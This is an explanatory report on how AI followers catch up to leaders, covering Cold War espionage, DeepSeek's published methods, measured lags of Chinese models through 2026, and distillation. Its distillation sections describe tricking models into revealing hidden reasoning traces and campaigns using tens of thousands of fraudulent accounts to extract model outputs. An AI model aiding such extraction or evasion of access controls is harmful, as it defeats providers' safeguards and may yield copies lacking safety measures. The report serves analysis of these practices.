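Espionage had a modest total effect. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without it, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 figures imply that East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989, so without espionage it would have been about 30 percent as productive. But espionage was cheap. The last head of the foreign intelligence service gave its yearly operating budget as 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks, while the 2017 paper puts the benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks. Both figures are rough, and the budget may leave out much of the cost.

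Computers and electronics are the most relevant industry for AI, because the technology was changing fast and the Stasi wanted it most. More than 100,000 of the stolen items concerned this sector. The productivity gap still widened, with West German productivity in the sector going from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The economists estimate that it would have been 6.6 times without espionage.

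The gains came mainly from a few very valuable items and from industries already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the largest gaps, espionage had no statistically clear effect. Engineers who were not too far behind could presumably make better use of what they received, as Kurchatov's physicists had.

Espionage also displaced domestic research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, and the Stasi boasted of the research costs it had saved. Meyersson told the journal *Science*, as quoted by OODA Loop, that espionage is "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the program ultimately a failure because it stalled when East Germany turned to advanced computing. In 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit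 memory chip. Informants delivered both in 1988, but East Germany never made the chip on a commercial scale.

A follower that neglects its own research depends on continued access to the leader's. If the leader finds the spies, the follower may need longer to catch up than if it had never stolen anything. The follower could therefore easily lose its confidence in catching up, along with any restraint that depends on that confidence.

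### Weapons that are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that in advanced weapons, countries that are behind no longer have the "advantage of backwardness" that many scholars have assumed, which comes from using the leader's research without paying for it. They compare two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with a heavier battery of big guns than any before it, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. A century later, China was still struggling to build fighters as good as American ones, even though it could buy parts on world markets and steal designs over the internet.

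They attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons. In War on the Rocks, they write that very small mistakes can make a modern aircraft fail or become visible to the enemy. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they note that an engine with a 0.1 percent chance of failure isn't good enough for a single-engine fighter. Stolen drawings show the shape of a turbine blade, but much of the skill of making one that survives the heat is learned through practice. China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth, so it had to develop several industries at once.

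*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, a non-profit that advises the American government, is less reassuring for the United States. It says that most of the Chinese military's current capabilities came from absorbing foreign technology, though it agrees that the most advanced systems are hard to copy. Events since 2019 suggest that Gilli and Gilli were right about the difficulty of copying but perhaps too confident about how long it would protect the American lead. China now builds its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers with Chinese engines, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft. A follower also doesn't have to copy the weapon it fears. China has threatened American aircraft carriers with missiles, which are much cheaper than a matching fleet.

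### Are AI models hard to copy in the same way?

Gilli and Gilli's argument doesn't fit AI model weights well. A thief with the plans of a jet engine still has to build the engine, and small errors can ruin it. Stolen weights are already the finished product, and copying them introduces no errors.

Their argument applies much better to the chips needed to run the model. Making advanced chips takes extraordinary precision and many specialised suppliers, and East Germany's experience with the 1-megabit chip suggests that having a sample to copy helps little. The argument also partly applies to training the next model, because the weights don't include everything the leader's engineers learned. A state that wants to use a stolen model in weapons or military planning has to connect it to many other systems, and mistakes there could be as damaging as a faulty engine.

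A much older theft may be a closer match. Glitz and Meyersson mention two monks who smuggled silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century, probably hidden in bamboo canes, which let the Byzantine Empire produce its own silk. The Byzantines needed only people who could raise the worms and enough mulberry leaves to feed them, much as the thief of an AI model needs engineers and chips. They didn't have to understand how the Chinese had domesticated the silkworm. But one theft was enough for them because silkworms, unlike AI models, weren't improving every few months.

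## How fast have followers caught up since DeepSeek's models of 2025?

Since early 2025, the best Chinese AI models have usually been between two and eight months behind the best American ones. That is quick by historical standards. Germany needed about three years to match HMS *Dreadnought*, and the Soviet Union needed four to test an atomic bomb.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did the most to change expectations of how fast followers could catch up. It released a general-purpose model, V3, in December 2024, and a reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent one, o1-preview, only four months before R1.

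### What DeepSeek borrowed and what it added

DeepSeek is a good example of algorithmic diffusion because it published its methods in unusual detail. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the R1 paper (2025) describe the four techniques most relevant here.

A standard language model uses all its weights on every token, which is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into small parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. In most layers of DeepSeek's V3, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert always runs. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on any one token, which cuts the cost of training and running it. The router can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. Developers usually penalise uneven choices during training, but the penalty also interferes with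 learning the main task. DeepSeek instead lowers an expert's routing score when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is idle.

To avoid repeating calculations when it looks back at earlier text, a model also stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token. In a long conversation, these lists can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's models store one much shorter list per token and rebuild what they need from it. V2, which introduced this method in May 2024, needed 93 percent less memory for the stored lists than DeepSeek's previous large model.

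Most laboratories trained models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's training calculations with lower-precision 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and which the chips can multiply about twice as fast. Since 8 bits allow at most 256 different values, rounding errors can ruin a long training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large number wouldn't cause the others to be rounded to zero, and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

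R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good outputs and adjusts its weights to make them more likely. DeepSeek relied mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward r, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then compares the attempts with one another:

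advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems have to suit its level. On AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, an experimental model called R1-Zero went from 15.6 percent to about 71 percent through this training alone. R1 itself, which started from a few thousand worked examples, scored 79.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1.

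| Technique | Already public | DeepSeek's own part |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google's work from 2017 on, and an open model from the French company Mistral in 2023 | Many small experts, and balancing them without a penalty |
| Compressed attention memory | Google's methods for sharing the stored lists between parts of a model | Storing one compressed list |
| Low-precision training | 8-bit number formats from Nvidia, Arm and Intel (2022) | Using them for most of a very large training run |
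| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | An OpenAI algorithm from 2017 that needs a second network to judge progress | The simpler group comparison, and evidence that it works without worked examples |

Most of what DeepSeek borrowed came from papers. Staff moves seem to have mattered less, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, then built its Kimi K2 of July 2025 on a design very close to that of DeepSeek's V3. A follower that publishes its improvements also helps the leader, since American companies have adopted Chinese ideas for making models cheaper to run, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?", 祁 [Qi], 2026).

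### What seeing o1 was worth

When OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, it published a few samples of the model's reasoning and a chart showing that accuracy on the AIME math exam rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. But it kept the training method secret and showed users only summaries of the reasoning. Competitors learned that the approach worked and roughly what a successful result looked like, but they had to work out the training method themselves.

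DeepSeek had published its group-comparison method in a paper on mathematics seven months before o1-preview, but hadn't used it to build a general reasoning model. It released a preview of one on November 20, ten weeks after o1-preview. The timing suggests that seeing o1-preview work helped DeepSeek a good deal, probably because the company then knew where to put its people and chips. It's hard to say how many months this saved, because DeepSeek's underlying models were improving during 2024 anyway, and the R1 paper found that this kind of training does much less for a small model than for a large one.

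Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI's o1 relied on a second model that graded each step of the working, or on a search through possible next steps like a chess program's. DeepSeek tried both with little success, so the demonstration of o1 didn't keep it from pursuing unproductive methods. At almost the same time as DeepSeek published its recipe for R1, Moonshot published a similar one for Kimi k1.5. Two followers found much the same answer within about four months of the demonstration, so a visible success and the public literature were probably enough for a skilled team, though OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

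### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, $5.576 million, made as much news as the model. The figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million hours the company used on Nvidia H800 chips. The main training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle long texts took 119,000, and final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do the work in about eight weeks.

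The V3 report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would have been about $60 million at roughly $30,000 each. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training for R1 at $294,000, but that training started from the finished V3. The $5.6 million is roughly what a competitor with the complete recipe would pay to repeat V3's final training run, and DeepSeek spent far more than that to reach the point where it could do the run.

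DeepSeek used little compute. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training the May 2025 version of R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. The original GPT-4 of March 2023, a much weaker model, took about five times as many (2.1 × 10²⁵). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August after perhaps eleven times as many, though Epoch marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative. A follower should need less compute, since the leader has already run the failed experiments and everyone's methods improve in the meantime.

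Borrowed methods let DeepSeek do more with the chips it had. These were H800s, which Nvidia made for sale to China under American export rules by slowing the connections between chips on a better model. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own software to keep the chips computing while data moved between them, and limited how many machines each token was sent to.

### The record from January 2025 to December 2026

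The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, into one score. SCSP, a Washington think tank, uses it in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* to compare the best American and Chinese models. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 in November 2025. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP read most of these values off a chart, so a difference of a point or two means little. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, differ by about 8 points.

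A lag in months is easier to relate to a power shift than a gap in points. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the release of an open-weight model and the earlier release of the first proprietary model that scored at least as well. The scores come from an index that keeps the same scale over time. R1's lag was 130 days, counted from the release of o1-preview. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation with the ECI. Its estimates of October 2025 and May 2026 cover open models in general, while its *Open-weight models* also lists a separate result for cybersecurity.

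The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. In 2025 it found that several DeepSeek models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model so far, but still behind American models. CAISI's later evaluations also estimate how far behind the Chinese models are. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company released in June.

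Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports on three newer networks with better defences.

| Source and date | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, for January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
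| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open-weight models, on average | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open-weight models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, for July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
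| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, cybersecurity only | 4 to 5 months |

Followers were three to eight months behind in nearly every case, with no steady trend up or down. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in cybersecurity for most of 2025, so that gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch's estimate of the overall gap rose slightly.

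### Why the measurements disagree

Tests of a single model, Kimi K3, gave very different pictures of how far followers had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month lead. A week later, the British and American testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

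Developers can also choose to report the tests on which their models do well. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about two months behind, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that nobody outside could have trained for. On one of these, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On an old AIME-style mathematics contest, the scores were 97 and 100.

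The mathematics result looks close partly because the contest has become too easy. CAISI assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts its results to a scale on which a 400-point lead makes the odds of solving any given task ten times better. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. If V4 Pro solves 97 percent of some easy tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.8 percent, and the two look equal. If V4 Pro solves half of some harder tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent. On very hard tasks the gap in success rates shrinks again, and GPT-5.5 should solve about 12 percent if V4 Pro solves about 1 percent.

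K3 was less reliable than the best American models. Taking over one of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while they succeeded in six or seven. K3 had caught up if the measure is a first success, but on average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users on October 23 but planned to publish the weights only on November 4, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Raschka counts to the second date and gets 64 days, while counting to the first would give 52. The date a company finished training a model would better show when it reached that level of capability, but companies rarely publish it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August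 2022 and released it in March 2023. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is longer than the measured one.

The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on July 27. If no better open model appeared in the meantime, the lag had grown to about 195 days by November 4, when K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 days. By December 3 it was back to 93. The lag averaged nearly five months from July to November, although people quoted figures of two or three months at each release.

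Progress by the leader also comes in jumps, so a small difference in scores can add months. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 was five months behind if the lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro, but more than eight if it is counted from GPT-5, which K2.6 narrowly beat. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines through both sides' models. Trend lines, which CAISI also uses, avoid this problem but can hide a real change of pace. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's ranges for K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, even though GPT-5.5 is almost 7 points ahead.

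The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are separate measures, because some American companies release open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released in December, so the gap between open and closed models partly reflects which companies choose to publish their weights. Counting closed models made no difference to the Chinese lag in April 2026, because Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored slightly below Kimi K2.6, which came out the same day. It could matter if Chinese companies begin to keep their best models closed.

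### Is the gap widening again?

By October 2026, people in China were asking whether the country's models were finished. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"; 佘 [She], 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google brought out one flagship after another, while Chinese companies had released only smaller, cheaper models since late July. K3.1 Pro then came fourth in the world on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which expected the gap between the best open and closed models to fall from 12 points to 3.

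A few days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability, and the nine tests include long tasks in coding and scientific computing. On this version, according to 祁, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and K3.1 Pro scores 47, which puts K3.1 Pro twelfth. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a gap of 11 or 12 points instead of 18. The reports may differ because they used different versions of the index or compared different models, but both gaps are much larger than 3 points.

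Changing the test can widen the measured gap between two models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 and Kimi K3 at 57. After an earlier revision of the index, the same models scored 50 and 44, according to a company announcement archived by The Code. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* also lists K3 at 44. The gap had doubled from 3 points to 6, although neither company had changed its model. The old tests had probably become too easy for both models to show a difference that already existed.

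Raschka's figures are more useful here because the index has a constant scale, and they don't show a growing lag. K3 matched a level that American companies had reached in late April, and K3.1 Pro matched one from September 1. Moonshot covered about 130 days of American progress in the 100 days between the two weight releases. It did this without a new base model, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with additional training.

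The gap in points may still have grown, because the leader has sped up. Judging by the levels Raschka gives, the best American score rose by about 14 points between June 9 and September 1, and by about 31 between September 1 and December 3. These figures are rough, since the earlier American models' scores could be slightly higher than the levels they reached first. But they show how a follower can stay three months behind while the gap in points roughly doubles.

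Two reports from late November and early December were more pessimistic about Chinese models' prospects. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. 祁 added that American companies increasingly use their own models for research. These are reasons to expect a longer lag, but measurements up to December don't yet confirm it. AISI thought that the gap in cybersecurity had broadly held.

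The longer record is also a reason for caution about a few months in which followers fall behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into three periods, which began with large-scale training, reasoning models and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each period, a leading company jumps ahead with a breakthrough. Others then work out what it did, partly by studying the released product, and close the gap. Open models matched the first closed model of each new period in about half the time it had taken in the period before. This comparison understates how far behind followers are, because the leader has usually improved on its first model by then, but it does suggest that breakthroughs have become harder to keep exclusive.

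### What a lag of a few months means for a power shift

If a power shift lasts only as long as the follower's lag, the lags recorded so far give a follower little reason to attack. In the earlier example, the follower loses about 0.12 from an eight-month shift and 0.3 from attacking, so an attack isn't worthwhile even if the leader concedes nothing.

Past lags give a follower only a rough idea of how long it would take to reach the leader's present level. Claude Fable 5 set a new standard on June 9, 2026, and the first Chinese open-weight model to pass it on Raschka's index was apparently K3.1 Pro, almost five months later. The record covers less than two years, when followers could still read about many of the leader's methods and use its products. A future jump could take much longer to match.

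China has also remained behind throughout. It recovers each loss after a few months, but by then the leader has moved on, so its disadvantage is better described as lasting than as a single temporary loss. In the example, if the leader offers no compensation, the permanent yearly loss that a follower can tolerate falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, a twelfth of its present share. So far, though, there is little sign that the United States has used its lead in models to force large concessions from China.

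Perceptions of the lag have changed much faster than the lag itself. Between July and December 2026, commentators went from declaring the American lead gone to asking whether China had lost its way, while Raschka's figures for the lag at each release of Kimi weights fell from 95 days to 64. A government that relied on headlines could have changed its mind twice in six months about catching up. That is a problem for an argument that depends on the follower's confidence, because a follower that lost confidence over a revised benchmark might begin planning sabotage without good reason.

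A benchmark score also doesn't measure military power. AISI's older simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and none of the general indexes tests whether a model can plan an air campaign or find a submarine. A country also needs chips to run its models in large numbers, although followers' models are often cheap to use, which partly offsets this need. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far.

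A model that is months behind the best can still do serious damage, for example by attacking a browser whose users haven't yet installed a security fix. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of the browser, the model worked backwards from the fixes to create attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

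## How does distillation work, and how much of the catch-up does it explain?

Published methods account for some of the speed with which Chinese companies have followed American ones. American companies and officials say distillation accounts for much of the rest.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about unauthorised distillation, in which a company breaks the provider's terms or gets around its access controls. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American AI companies, calls this adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026) and warns that the copy may lack the original's safety measures. Toner (2026) notes in Senate testimony that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat such use of their models as a breach of contract.

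### From probabilities to text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the technique its name in 2015. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next and then draws one of them. In the original form of distillation, the student sees all of the teacher's probabilities, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

Here tᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, sᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible token. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", and the teacher gives "sofa" 60 percent, "bed" 30 percent and "roof" 10 percent. A student that gives them 40, 30 and 30 percent has a loss of about 1.03. The loss is lowest, about 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Each example gives the student more information than a single right answer would, because it also learns from the teacher's second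 and third choices.

Hinton and colleagues also flattened the probabilities to make the student pay more attention to unlikely tokens. They divided each of the model's raw scores, zᵢ, by a number τ called the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities:

tᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(zⱼ/τ)

A temperature of 2 changes the teacher's probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent to about 47, 33 and 19 percent. Training applies the same temperature to the student's scores.

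A company can do this with its own models or with open-weight ones, but not through a paid interface. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that these services don't expose the necessary information. (Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, which builds fully open models.) The company gets only the teacher's text, so it writes many prompts, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to predict the rest token by token.

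If the teacher writes "sofa", the student's loss on that token is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. Averaged over many answers, the loss is the same 1.03 as before, since the teacher writes "sofa" 60 percent of the time. But the student needs many more examples to learn what it could have learned immediately from the full set of probabilities.

Both forms share a weakness when the student trains only on the teacher's text. In use, the student continues from its own text, so an early error can lead it into situations that the teacher's examples never covered. A student that makes an error on 1 percent of steps has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without one. Reinforcement learning helps because it trains the model on its own attempts, including those that start badly.

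### Four uses of a stronger model

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways Chinese developers use American models. The broadest is generating synthetic data. The stronger model invents scenarios, tasks and solutions, which are useful because good text on the internet is limited.

Developers particularly want reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers, because the final answer to a hard problem doesn't show how to reach it. American companies hide most of this working for that reason, but users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the traces. He also thinks this copied text is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.

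A stronger model can also clean a developer's existing data by removing duplicates, junk and subtle mistakes. According to Interconnects, most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind, in which the developer pays for a lot of processing to get a few good training tokens.

The fourth use is grading. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and if the grader scores more or less at random, the student model learns nothing useful. A program can grade a sum or run a test, but it can't easily check whether a model has translated a whole codebase into another programming language and kept every feature, to use CNAS's example. A very capable model might be able to.

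According to Lambert, Thompson (2026) argues in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that distillation is becoming more important as training shifts to reinforcement learning, because Chinese companies can use the best American models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert replies on the Interconnects podcast that this would be far too slow and expensive, because a big training run includes millions of attempts. He recalls a figure of 20 to 40 million for one American company's final run. He also says a grader built for the task might work just as well.

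Lambert's view fits the available numbers better. Anthropic attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, some of them for grading. Even if all of them had been for grading, they would have covered less than 1 percent of a run of 20 million attempts. DeepSeek could instead have used the grades to train its own grader, which would take far fewer exchanges than grading every attempt. Lambert thinks this or a small experiment is the likely explanation.

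### What distillation achieves in experiments

DeepSeek's R1 paper includes an unusually clean comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning. The company took a 32-billion-weight base model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. It trained another copy only to predict the text of about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen models on the same examples, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses those results to show how much ability is lost as the student model gets smaller.

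| Model | Training | AIME (school contest) | MATH (easier contest problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | R1's text | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | R1's text | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
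| Qwen, 7 billion | R1's text | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | R1's text | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled model with 32 billion weights did better on all three tests than the one that had learned by trial and error, and by more than 25 points on AIME. Even the distilled model with 14 billion weights beat the larger trial-and-error model. A small model rarely solves a hard problem by itself, so it has few successes to learn from, while a teacher model can provide thousands of solutions.

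Distillation had some of its advantage because reinforcement learning on language models was so new. Within a few months, researchers at ByteDance had raised the same base model's AIME score without a teacher, to 50 percent with one improved method (DAPO) and to about 60 percent with another (VAPO). VAPO's result cut distillation's lead from 25 points to about 12. The R1 paper concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

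Epoch AI tries to measure the benefit of distillation as a saving in compute. On MATH, the distilled Qwen models matched models whose initial training used orders of magnitude more compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Evidence from a wider range of tasks is more limited. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but its developers also used methods other than distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and people comparing the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time.

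Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can make a company's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. That would probably not be enough for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to close the gap with Anthropic, which spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two put together.

Distilled models have some predictable weaknesses. In the table, smaller models score steadily lower on the science test, and the smallest does little better than the 25 percent it would get by guessing. A small model has less room to store facts, and Epoch notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Developers may also choose training examples that resemble popular tests, so that the student does better on those tests than in general use. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li and colleagues,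 2025) found that models with 3 billion weights or fewer often learned more from short, simple reasoning than from the long reasoning of a very strong teacher.

Larger students don't always benefit from the strongest teacher either. Lambert says on the Interconnects podcast that researchers have repeatedly tried to improve the best open collection of reasoning examples by replacing its teacher, an old model called QwQ-32B, with a much stronger one. They haven't succeeded, and nobody knows why. Chinese companies may have found an unpublished solution, but if they haven't, access to the latest American model is worth less than one would expect.

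Older research cast more doubt on distillation in general. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge, coding or reasoning. Those models learned mostly from finished answers, whereas the R1 experiments show that a student model can gain real ability from long, written-out reasoning.

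### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A further disclosure in June also named Alibaba. By October, SCSP put the total at at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts.

These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. SCSP notes that nobody has verified them independently. Anthropic also had to judge which exchanges were attempts at distillation and which were ordinary use.

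The last column below applies Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He used it only for Moonshot and MiniMax, estimating 150 to 400 billion tokens. The figures for Alibaba and DeepSeek are extrapolations.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks it was after | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning in long tasks | 290 to 720 |
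| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | 130 to 325 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, operating a computer, vision | 34 to 85 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers to political questions | 1.5 to 4 |

Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign ran from April 22 to June 5, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The companies allegedly hid behind intermediaries that resell access to American models. According to CNAS, one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

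Other American companies have made similar claims. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single attempt to extract reasoning traces, but didn't name a culprit. In a February memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines," according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* describes a September advisory from American security agencies on what they called the "systematic extraction" of proprietary capabilities.

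The 150 to 400 billion tokens are a small amount for a large model's initial training, but a lot for the later stage at which a developer shapes the model's behaviour with good examples. They equal only 1 to 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. The Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens in the later stage for Olmo 3, and according to Interconnects, ten times as much would be very reasonable.

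Epoch AI estimates that R1's own examples came to 6.4 billion tokens. A third of the tokens taken from Claude would be 8 to 21 times as many, although CNAS, which cites Epoch's estimate, writes that they would exceed it by orders of magnitude. DeepSeek, the company most often accused, took so little from Claude that Lambert expects a negligible effect on its models.

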